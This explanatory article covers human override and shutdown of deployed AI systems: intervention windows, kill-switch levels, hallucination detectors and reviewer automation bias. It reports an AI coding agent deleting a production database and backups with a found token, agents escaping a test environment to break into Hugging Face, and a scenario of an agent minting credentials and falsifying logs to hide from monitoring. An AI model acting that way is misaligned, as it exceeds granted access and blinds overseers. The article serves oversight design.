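# Human override and shutdown mechanisms for deployed AI systems

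## What an override must do and how much time it has

A human override is any action by which a person corrects, blocks, pauses, reverses or stops what an AI system does. The idea is older than AI. Refineries and chemical plants have emergency shutdown systems that halt a process when conditions turn hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), takes those systems as the model for the "AI kill switches" that US lawmakers now propose. A shutdown switch, or kill switch, is a means of stopping an AI system or cutting off access to it. Smaller interventions are overrides too, such as rejecting a draft, restoring a deleted file, or replacing a deployed model or feature with an earlier version (a rollback).

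Two situations make overrides especially difficult. The first is a confident false output, which is a false statement or wrong decision that an AI system gives without any sign of doubt. Suppose a clerk in a benefits office asks an AI assistant whether a claimant's small inheritance counts as income. The assistant says it does, citing a regulation that parliament repealed two years ago, and the clerk copies the answer into a refusal letter. The second is synthetic content, which is text, images, audio or video that AI has made or altered. Suppose someone posts an AI-generated photograph of a burst dam above a small town on a night of heavy rain. Within an hour, families are driving out along a flooded road and fire engines are heading for a dam that is intact. Nobody in the benefits office notices the error, whereas everyone in the town notices the photograph before anyone can tell whether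 it is real.

### Approval, supervision and withdrawal

The tightest form of control is human review, in which a person checks each output and must approve it before it takes effect. Because the output waits for approval, the reviewer can in principle take as long as the case needs. In practice, work piles up and reviewers let errors through, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when there is evidence against it. The clerk in the example was a human reviewer, and the false sentence still went out.

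Under supervision, the system acts first, while a person watches and can interrupt. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, often work this way. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a range from tools that only propose an action, through systems that hand control back when they meet something unexpected, to systems that run continuously, subject only to a human override. The European Union's AI Act requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A safe state is one in which a stopped system does no further harm, and it differs from machine to machine. An escalator can usually stop anywhere, but a chemical plant that stops abruptly may release the substance it should contain, so trained operators shut it down in a set order. A software agent that halts halfway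 through moving a customer's records may leave them incomplete in both places.

Withdrawal takes the whole system out of use. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so, as Perez recounts, it withdrew both models from everyone. Access came back in stages, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

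People can also decide in advance when an intervention should happen, so that nobody has to be present when it does. In abstention, a system gives no answer, or refers the case to a person, when its answer is too likely to be wrong. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts or slows an activity once the activity passes a measured limit.

### The timing condition

An override helps only if it is complete before the damage is. The intervention window is the time between the start of a fault and the point at which nobody can prevent its harm any longer. For an override to work,

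time to detect + time to decide + time to act + time to take effect < intervention window.

Detection lasts until a person or a monitoring program notices the fault. The decision ends when someone with authority chooses a response, or a rule set by such a person determines it. Acting means carrying out that response. The fourth term, the easiest to forget, is the time the effects last after the action. For example, pressure stays in a pipe for a while after a valve is closed, and screenshots of a post can remain after it is deleted.

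The condition comes from industrial safety. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial plants, gives the definition in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. Process safety time is the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not operate. The safety system should be fast enough to prevent that event under worst-case conditions. *Configuring the safety program*, part of a manual for Siemens safety controllers, requires that the maximum response time, not the typical one, be shorter than the process safety time.

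Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, writes the requirement as an inequality for a safety instrumented function (SIF), the chain of devices that detects one hazard and responds to it:

sensor time + logic time + final-element time < process safety time − trip delay.

The final element is the part that does the physical work, such as a valve. The trip delay allows for a function that triggers slightly late because its setting is imprecise. Dearden uses the response times expected at the end of the equipment's service period, after valves have begun to stick and sensors to foul. A common rule of thumb keeps the total response time below half the process safety time. Dearden calculates that this leaves room for response times to lengthen by about 7% a year, compounded, over ten years. That margin is ample for a valve but may not be enough for an override that depends on a person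 answering an alert at three in the morning.

Carmakers use a measure called the fault tolerant time interval. ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, defines it as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* treats it as similar to process safety time and matches the standard's "fault handling time interval" to the safety system's response.

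The start and end of the interval are both harder to determine than the formulas suggest. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) reports that car engineers can record definitively when a fault occurs, but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. Dearden notes that the initiating event "may be indeterminate", and so starts the clock when a measurement crosses the trip point. For AI systems, that choice would hide the largest delay. If the clock started only with an alarm, a month in which nobody questioned a false statement would not be counted. The intervention window therefore has to start with the fault.

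Process engineers also insist that the safety system be separate from what it guards. According to the *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) of PTQ, a refining magazine, the safety system must share no sensors, logic or final elements with the ordinary control system. An AI agent that can edit its own logs or holds the password to its own monitor breaks that rule.

An override can be slow even when the equipment is fast. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Perez reports that video shows riders passing for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Pressing the button takes about a second, so nearly all of the delay came from people not recognising the danger or not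 deciding that it was their responsibility to act.

Sometimes the response cannot get any faster. A train needs a certain time to brake and, as Perez points out, no rule can shorten it. Regulators instead set speed limits and the spacing between trains so that trains can stop in time. Similar options for AI systems include limiting how many actions an agent may take per minute or delaying when an action becomes final.

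### Seconds, hours and weeks

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, and the backups stored beside it. It did this with one command to the startup's cloud provider, Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent had found an access token on a user's machine. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything, but it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Railway's API carried out the command immediately and offered no way to undo it.

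When the window for stopping a system is only seconds long, the main limit is how quickly a person can decide. In a nine-second window, even a perfect monitor would have left a person no time to read the alert. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, adopted a new response procedure after its agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Automated alerts now page staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, as The Next Web (2026) reports. That limit is 200 times as long as the nine-second window, but the procedure might have been quick enough for the incident that prompted it. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).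 This is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, but it shows that judging whether a response is fast enough requires measuring the time available.

Railway responded by lengthening the window. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface would stay reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through its website already did. The change doesn't slow the agent or make customers more watchful, but it gives them two days to notice and undo a mistake. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* describes a similar feature, which keeps deleted data for seven days by default and for up to 90 if the customer chooses. When people can undo a harm, the window stays open until the means of undoing it expires, so a slow human decision may be good enough.

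The PocketOS case shows two limits of reversibility. Railway recovered the database but could not restore the 30 hours the customer had lost. An undo mechanism must also be protected from the action it is meant to reverse. The agent's command had cascaded to the backups and made them appear unavailable, so Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well, according to Abdelwahab.

Operators usually have hours to respond to a viral image. In December 2025, after a magnitude 3.3 earthquake in northwest England, a picture that was probably AI-generated appeared to show a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, and 32 services ran late, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). The rail minister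 later told parliament that Network Rail treats such an image like any unconfirmed report from the public. It cautions or halts trains and sends staff while it checks driver reports, cameras and structural sensors (Hendy, 2025, *Railways*).

Here, detection, meaning finding out that the picture is false, takes up most of the window. Halting the trains was easy, but it caused the delays. It still makes sense for Network Rail to stop trains before inspecting the bridge, because a late train is a recoverable loss and a train on a broken bridge is not. Most publishers of a false image have no physical site they can inspect to check it. Full Fact's *'Afghanistan earthquake' images used by major UK media outlets* recounts that several large British news outlets used earthquake pictures that were probably made with AI, and removed them only after a fact-checking organisation contacted them. Full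 Fact says it is difficult to be certain that any given image came from AI. Time to take effect matters too, since copies outlive the original post and much of its audience may have seen it and moved on before a correction appears.

There are weeks to correct the benefits office's refusal letter. Suppose the claimant can manage for four weeks before missing the rent. An official with the authority to reverse the decision could do it in an afternoon. Almost all the delay comes from detecting the error, because the letter looks like every other refusal and the claimant, the only person with a reason to doubt it, has probably never heard of the repealed regulation. If the claimant asks a lawyer on day 25, three days remain to get the decision reversed. Back payment would restore the money even months later, but a lost tenancy is much harder to restore, so the override must come before eviction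 to prevent that harm.

Perez's study of about 1,400 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, suggests that similar differences hold more widely. Roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis involved no stop. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases of informational, economic and societal harm mostly lacked someone with clear legal authority to intervene, while cases involving physical harm or agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means. Two language models from different laboratories classified the incidents using a protocol Perez fixed beforehand. The 80% figure probably overstates how often overrides are absent, because a database of harms will tend to miss cases where someone intervened before harm occurred.

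### The levels at which a stop can act

Large AI systems run across many computers, and Axios observes that there is no single plug to pull. Feldgoise and colleagues describe a series of intervention levels, from the hardware up to the software and communications through which a system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control of the stop at that level and may be neither the system's developer nor its owner. Every level offers both narrow and broad actions. On a network, someone can block one address or cut the connections between many, and in the physical infrastructure, they can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre.

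Commercial products already exist for the narrowest overrides. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that halts a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. For broader overrides, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper, sets out six escalating responses, listing who is responsible for each and why it would be most likely to fail. Chip-level stops are less developed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips among the controls that data centres could adopt. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence, but said that existing versions of the technology would need hardening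 against attempts to bypass them.

| Level | Who controls it | What else stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request or session | The organisation using the agent | Little or nothing | The agent may continue in another session |
| Agent or account | That organisation, or its cloud provider | For an account, all of the company's agents | The agent may hold credentials nobody knows about |
| Model | The developer | Every customer's use of the model | Copies may run on hardware outside the developer's control |
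| Network | Internet carriers, exchanges and hosting sites | Other traffic on the blocked connections | One missed path can be enough |
| Chip | The data centre operator or, under the proposal, whoever issues the licence | Other work on the same chip | Today's mechanisms need hardening |
| Data centre | Its operator | Every customer's work in the building | The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
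| Electricity supply | The utility or grid operator | The whole site | Backup power can keep the site running |

Anyone can run a copy of an open-weight model because its developer has published the trained parameters, so no action on the model itself can withdraw it. Developers can lose control of closed models too. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data centre space. The original developer has no operational control over the adapted agent. The agent creates extra credentials for itself and feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong.

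The right level depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking an address or restricting account access could be enough to stop a malicious customer of a commercial model. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader stops at once and more coordination. Whoever gives the order has to work out where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. Answering each of these questions adds to the time needed to decide or act.

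Broader stops therefore tend to be slower as well as more damaging to bystanders. Colgan and colleagues call cutting the electricity the least precise and most costly response on their ladder, and they cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. They exclude from their analysis any agent that can re-establish itself on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue a shutdown order, because they think pulling the plug is unlikely to work in that case.

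## Detecting a false answer that sounds certain

The benefits office had four weeks to correct its letter but did not know about the error for most of that time. A detector that checked each draft before it was sent could cut the delay in finding such an error from weeks to seconds. However, it would have to distinguish false sentences from true ones, and their wording gives very little indication of which are false.

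### Why fluent text can be false

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to reproduce the patterns in an enormous body of text. Spelling and grammar follow rules that recur in millions of documents, so models now rarely get them wrong. Dates of birth follow no such rules, and if one appears in the text once or never, the model can still produce a well-formed date in a sentence that reads as smoothly as a true one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

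The paper, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proves that pretraining leads to such errors even when the training text contains no mistakes. The proof compares writing with the easier task of classifying statements as valid or false. Any language model can do the second job: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. Leaving aside two correction terms, which are small for facts like birthdays,

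rate of false outputs ≥ 2 × rate of misclassified statements.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, nothing in that text distinguishes the correct date from the other 364. A classifier that judges whether a stated birthday is correct must therefore often fail, and so must a model that writes one. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a newly pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

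Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess that might be right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded this way and the tenth gave at most partial credit for "I don't know". This part of their paper argues from incentives rather than from an experiment. Human raters may add to the effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their ratings rewards plausible inventions.

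### Calibration, coverage and risk

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A useful confidence score must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A system that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a reviewer decide which answers to check.

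With abstention, the system answers only when its confidence score reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a calibrated assistant receives 1,000 questions. It has 95% confidence in its answers to 600 of them, 80% in 300 and 50% in the remaining 100.

| Confidence threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Risk |
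|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 140 | 100% | 14% |
| 75% | 900 | 90 | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 600 | 30 | 60% | 5% |

Raising the threshold from 75% to 90% prevents 60 wrong answers and withholds 240 right ones. Whether that is a good bargain depends on what a mistake costs. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target, t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then earns on average

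p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The deduction is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper misprints 2) and 9 points at 0.9. A model trained on such tests would gain nothing by bluffing.

A model that gives few wrong answers overall can still be wrong often when it does answer. On a deliberately hard multilingual test, Claude Mythos Preview gave wrong answers 12.1% of the time and "unsure" 55.2% of the time, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model. If both figures are shares of all questions, the model answered 44.8% of them (its coverage), and 27% of those answers were wrong (its risk). The balance between answering and abstaining can also change from one version to the next. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on questions it must answer from memory. It gives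 more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

### How often current models are wrong

How often a model answers wrongly varies widely with the questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in six fields, including law and software engineering. As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with refusals ignored, so about 12% of the answers were wrong and the remaining 9% or so were refusals or partial answers. Scores have risen quickly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, and the company has since removed the questions that had become too easy.

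The benchmark's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model did not get right, and is the share of them that it answered wrongly instead of partially or with a refusal. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Fable 5.2 has the best recall, but its figures imply a rate of roughly 57% (12 in 21), so it still gives a wrong answer more often than not when it lacks the right one. A model can also get a low rate without knowing much, by declining almost every question. On Artificial Analysis' earlier version of the test, the lowest rate in September was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

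Everyday questions are easier. Aigazine reports that when OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, an older model, on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, 0.8% of its claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The second figure is larger because a response usually makes many claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer model made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. OpenAI warns that such conversations overstate the error rate in ordinary use. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" for the company's internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items.

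Reliability on simple questions is a separate matter. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions that a model gets right every time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports a best score of 92.4%. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated policies or figures as current, as with the clerk's repealed regulation, and some applied the rules of one UK nation to all four.

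### How the main detectors work

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

The detection method that takes the least computation is to ask the model how sure it is, or to read the probability it gave to the words of its answer. This adds almost no delay. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Free text is harder because the same fact can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one wording partly reflects the choice of phrase. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes a general tendency for models to overestimate how often they are right.

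A second method asks the same question several times and looks for disagreement. Its best-known version is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues introduced as a hallucination detector in 2024, as *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) recounts. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps. The operator samples K answers, and another model groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. Each group's share of the answers, p, then enters the formula

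semantic entropy = −Σ p log p.

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. If five answers name one regulation, three name another and two name a third, the entropy is about 1.03, out of a maximum of 2.30 for ten different meanings. The system flags the answer if the entropy is above a chosen threshold.

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy and notes that methods of this kind need 5 to 20 generations per query. If each generation takes four seconds and they run one after another, the check takes 20 to 80 seconds. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but uses the same amount of computation. Either approach is acceptable for a letter that won't be handled until the afternoon, but the delay matters more in a live chat.

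Classifiers that use the model's internal activity avoid the repeated sampling. At every layer, a model computes a list of numbers, called its hidden state, for each token (a word or part of a word). Researchers label answers as true or false, record the hidden states, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two groups. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) instead used linear probes to estimate semantic entropy from hidden states. The added delay is small. *HalluGuard* (2026) reports less than a millisecond of extra processing per query, and *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) measured 31.9 to 32.9 milliseconds per token across its four set-ups on a small Llama model.

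The accuracy of these methods is much less certain than their speed. Published AUROCs for hidden-state methods reach 0.96, but *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that much of the field's reported success came from how researchers had built the benchmarks. On some of them, a simple measure of text similarity scored almost perfectly without access to the model. The study then compared 22 detection methods across 12 open models and six collections of text, controlling for these flaws. Most established methods performed close to chance. Only two trained probes on the upper layers did consistently better, one of which Hussain and Kantarcioglu had developed themselves.

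Probes can also run while a model is still generating its answer. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applied them to step-by-step reasoning, and one probe reached 91% accuracy on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct, was only 63%. When false steps are rare, a detector can classify most steps correctly and still be poor at finding the false ones.

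Customers who use a model through a commercial interface usually cannot see its hidden states. *Grounding Probes* (2026) works around this by having a second, open model read the answer and using that model's hidden states instead. The method belongs to a wider family that retrieves relevant documents and judges whether they support the answer's claims. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* lists one such checker with a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on true and false answers) of 74–77%, and another with an AUROC of 0.87.

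A source check is the most likely of these methods to catch the clerk's error, as long as the office keeps its copy of the law up to date. If the repealed regulation is still on file, the error will pass the check.

The delay from source checks is harder to determine. *Grounding Probes* averaged it over 2,700 test answers but timed some of the competing methods on different hardware, so those times can't be compared. For combinations of two detectors, the paper's figures assume that both run at once and take only as long as the slower one, but measured runs took about 1.33 times as long. The process engineers' rule also requires the slowest response time, which an average doesn't show.

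### What a flag is worth

Suppose an organisation produces 10,000 AI outputs a day and 2% of them are false. Its detector catches 80% of the false ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. There are 200 false outputs, of which it flags 160 and misses 40. There are also 9,800 sound outputs, and it flags 490 of those. A reviewer therefore receives 650 flags, and about three in four are false alarms. In general,

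share of flags that are real = cb / (cb + w(1 − b)),

where b is the share of outputs that are false (the base rate), c the share of those that the detector catches, and w the share of sound outputs that it wrongly flags.

The detector is still useful, because only about 0.4% of the 9,350 outputs it lets through are false, compared with 2% of all outputs. But as the underlying model improves, a smaller share of the flags are correct. If only 0.2% of outputs were false, the same detector would raise 515 flags a day, of which 16 would be correct. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in 97% of the cases they open may well stop checking carefully.

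False alarms matter at least as much as the catch rate, and they vary widely between detectors. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested several detectors on real peer reviews of scientific papers, in which annotators had identified 20 hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.7, using only a prompt, caught 17 and had a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. A version of the open model Qwen3-32B, trained for the task, caught all 20 but had a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. With only 20 hallucinations, each one shifts the catch rate by five percentage points, so the difference in false alarms is the more reliable result.

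*The Detectability Gap* (2026) tested a detector on LLaDA, a model that builds up its answer over 128 steps. With false alarms capped at 30%, the detector caught 66%, 69% and 88% of errors on three sets of trivia and factual questions. The median detection came at steps 28, 24 and 8, early enough to stop an answer before anyone reads it. According to the paper, the 30% ceiling needs to be checked against local needs and the consequences of unnecessary warnings.

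The table below shows the daily results those rates would give for the 10,000 outputs above. The rates come from different tasks, so the table shows the effect of false alarms and does not rank the detectors.

| Detector | False outputs caught (of 200) | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted (*HalluPeer*) | 170 | 29 | 85% |
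| Qwen3-32B, trained (*HalluPeer*) | 200 | 2,166 | 8% |
| LLaDA detector, lowest catch rate (*The Detectability Gap*) | 132 | up to 2,940 | about 4% at the cap |

An organisation with many reviewers and much to lose might still choose the trained Qwen model, perhaps with a second, stricter check on what it flags. *HalluPeer* suggests having a person or a stronger model make that final decision.

### Errors that repeat

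Some false outputs are harder to catch than others, which the arithmetic does not account for. Agreement tests measure whether a model's answers vary, so they can miss a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. If the training text contains many references to a regulation from before its repeal, ten samples may all cite it as if it were still in force. The semantic entropy is then zero, as it would be if all ten were correct.

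Errors can also become consistent within a single response. A model chooses each word based on the words before it, so once it has invented a court case, it easily invents a judge and date to match. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this in four open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for fabrications that directly followed another than for the first in a run. The later fabrications were also nearly four times as common (10,900 against 2,858), so the entropy test was weakest on the majority of errors.

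In the same study, the model's own uncertainty fell by half within one token of a fabrication, while its disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to fall as far. When Chakrabarti used a stronger model to steer the choice of words after that point, unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35–74%. This suggests that a detector needs information from outside the model it is checking. The models are small, though, and the paper's title could mislead. Larger models generally had a smaller share of unsupported claims overall, even though their accuracy fell more steeply between the start and end of a response.

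### Which outputs reach a reviewer

Public bodies often plan to send only uncertain outputs to a person, so the score that defines "uncertain" is very important. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested such a rule on a typical government task. GPT-4o, by then an old model, sorted 1,200 questions put to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics, and Yorke compared its labels with those of human coders. Eight versions of the set-up differed in reasonable ways, such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning first. Their accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels from different versions.

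Agreement between versions helped only partly. All eight versions gave the same label to 908 of the 1,199 questions with complete results, but for 191 of those the shared label differed from the human one. If the human labels are correct, an office that accepted every unanimous answer would have accepted answers to 76% of the questions, and 21% of those answers would have been wrong. Some of the human labels may be incorrect, since a question about a women's refuge in financial trouble can reasonably count as crime or as social welfare.

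The review rule flagged any output that scored below 0.99 for review. The score was the highest probability the model gave to a valid topic code at one chosen point in its output. In the default set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of outputs. Accuracy was 83.6% among the rest, compared with 69.6% for all outputs, so the score did pick out many of the doubtful cases. Across the eight versions, the rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs.

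The lowest figure came from the version that reasoned step by step before answering. Almost all its scores were close to 1, including those for labels that disagreed with the human coders. Yorke points out that the score may have come from a point in the text before the final answer, in which case it did not measure confidence in that answer. The experiment also did not have people review the flagged outputs. But an office using that version would have sent about 11 of the 1,200 questions to a reviewer and accepted the labels for the rest, nearly a third of which disagreed with the human coders.

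## Human review before an output takes effect

The detector in the earlier example sends reviewers 650 flagged outputs a day, of which 160 are false. If the reviewers recognise 70% of the false ones, they stop 112 and approve 48. The detector misses another 40, so 88 of the day's 200 false outputs still go out. Most experiments measuring how well people catch an AI's mistakes suggest that 70% is too high.

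### How often people reject a wrong answer

For an early controlled test described in *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) used US court records to build a risk-scoring tool about as accurate as those American courts use. They recruited 554 people online. Each person read profiles of 25 defendants whom courts had released before trial and estimated the chance that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. A randomly chosen group also saw the tool's estimates.

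People working alone wrongly predicted trouble for 17.7% of the defendants who caused none. The rate was 14.8% for those who saw a tool's risk estimate, and 10.1% for the tool alone. People changed the estimate in 59% of cases, and on balance their changes made it worse. More confident participants tended to be less accurate. Participants also raised the estimate more often for black defendants (30% of the time) than for white ones (22%). They were members of the public, so the result doesn't show how judges would behave.

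*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people reject wrong AI advice and how often they reject right advice. The 240 participants, who had bought or evaluated used cars, judged whether asking prices were reasonable. Each saw 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, which the researchers chose so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Participants rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and about 28% of the right advice. Their decisions were correct in 62% to 67% of cases, depending on how much detail the screen showed, compared with the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice.

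A short calculation shows when such reviewers are worth having. Let b again be the share of outputs that are false, while c and w now stand for the shares of false and sound outputs that reviewers reject. Where there are only two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong one always gives the right one, review raises accuracy only if

b × c > (1 − b) × w.

With c at 39% and w at 28%, review improves accuracy only if the system is wrong more than 42% of the time. Few organisations would deploy a system that bad. But accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, and one usually does more harm than the other. A wrongly rejected letter takes the benefits office a few minutes to redraft, whereas a wrongly approved one may lead to a claimant losing their home. If these reviewers read all 10,000 outputs in the example, review would be worthwhile only if releasing an error did at least 35 times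 as much harm as rejecting a sound output. If they read only the 650 flagged ones, the ratio falls to about 2.2. Even a mediocre detector makes mediocre reviewers much more useful, because it raises the share of errors in what they read.

Expert reviewers still miss or fail to correct many AI errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, after researchers had planted errors in some of the assessments. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the correct assessments. They often failed to act on their doubts, revising only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors answered incorrectly 66% of the time and the public 76%. People who saw no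 AI suggestion made fewer mistakes on the same questions.

The table applies these rates to the 650 flags. It is only a rough guide, because the tasks differ and reviewers may look more carefully when they know a detector has flagged something.

| Reviewers' performance | False outputs stopped (of 200) | False outputs released | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assumed 70% | 112 | 88 | Not specified |
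| Rates from Mishra and colleagues | 62 | 138 | 137 |
| Rates from *EduPanel* | 70 | 130 | 49 |

Some reviewers are good at rejecting an AI's wrong outputs. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help, and those that started with the right answer abandoned it for an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt correct advice. The 1.7% covers only questions that the teams could already answer, a considerable advantage over reviewers who don't know the subject. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose screening tool had sometimes shown them erroneous risk scores. The staff overrode many of the errors. One likely reason is that they had evidence from outside the tool, because they also knew what the caller had alleged.

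### Why errors get past a reviewer

Automation bias takes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice although other evidence contradicts it. Both can occur in the flagging example. Reviewers may approve a false output they are reviewing, and they have little reason to look at the 40 false outputs the detector did not flag. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews research showing that experts are also susceptible, and that the bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify.

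The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people completed an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they already viewed AI favourably. A review screen creates the same difference in effort if reviewers can approve an output with one click but must give a written reason for every rejection.

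Agreement between systems can mislead reviewers further. In the used-car experiment, some participants could see separate assessments based on the photographs and on the technical details. When the two agreed, people followed the advice more often, although it was no more likely to be right. When the two disagreed, people behaved as if they had not been told. With the most detailed screen, participants accepted 77% of correct advice, up from 68% with the least detailed one, but they rejected only 35% of wrong advice, down from 44%. The extra detail made them more likely to accept advice but no better at spotting errors. The question-answering teams gave up a correct answer more than 10% of the time when two AIs gave the same wrong one. Two models trained on similar text can share an error, just as repeated samples from one model can.

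#### Rare errors

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy, without AI. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51% of those images. Misses fell as cancerous cells became more common, while false alarms rose.

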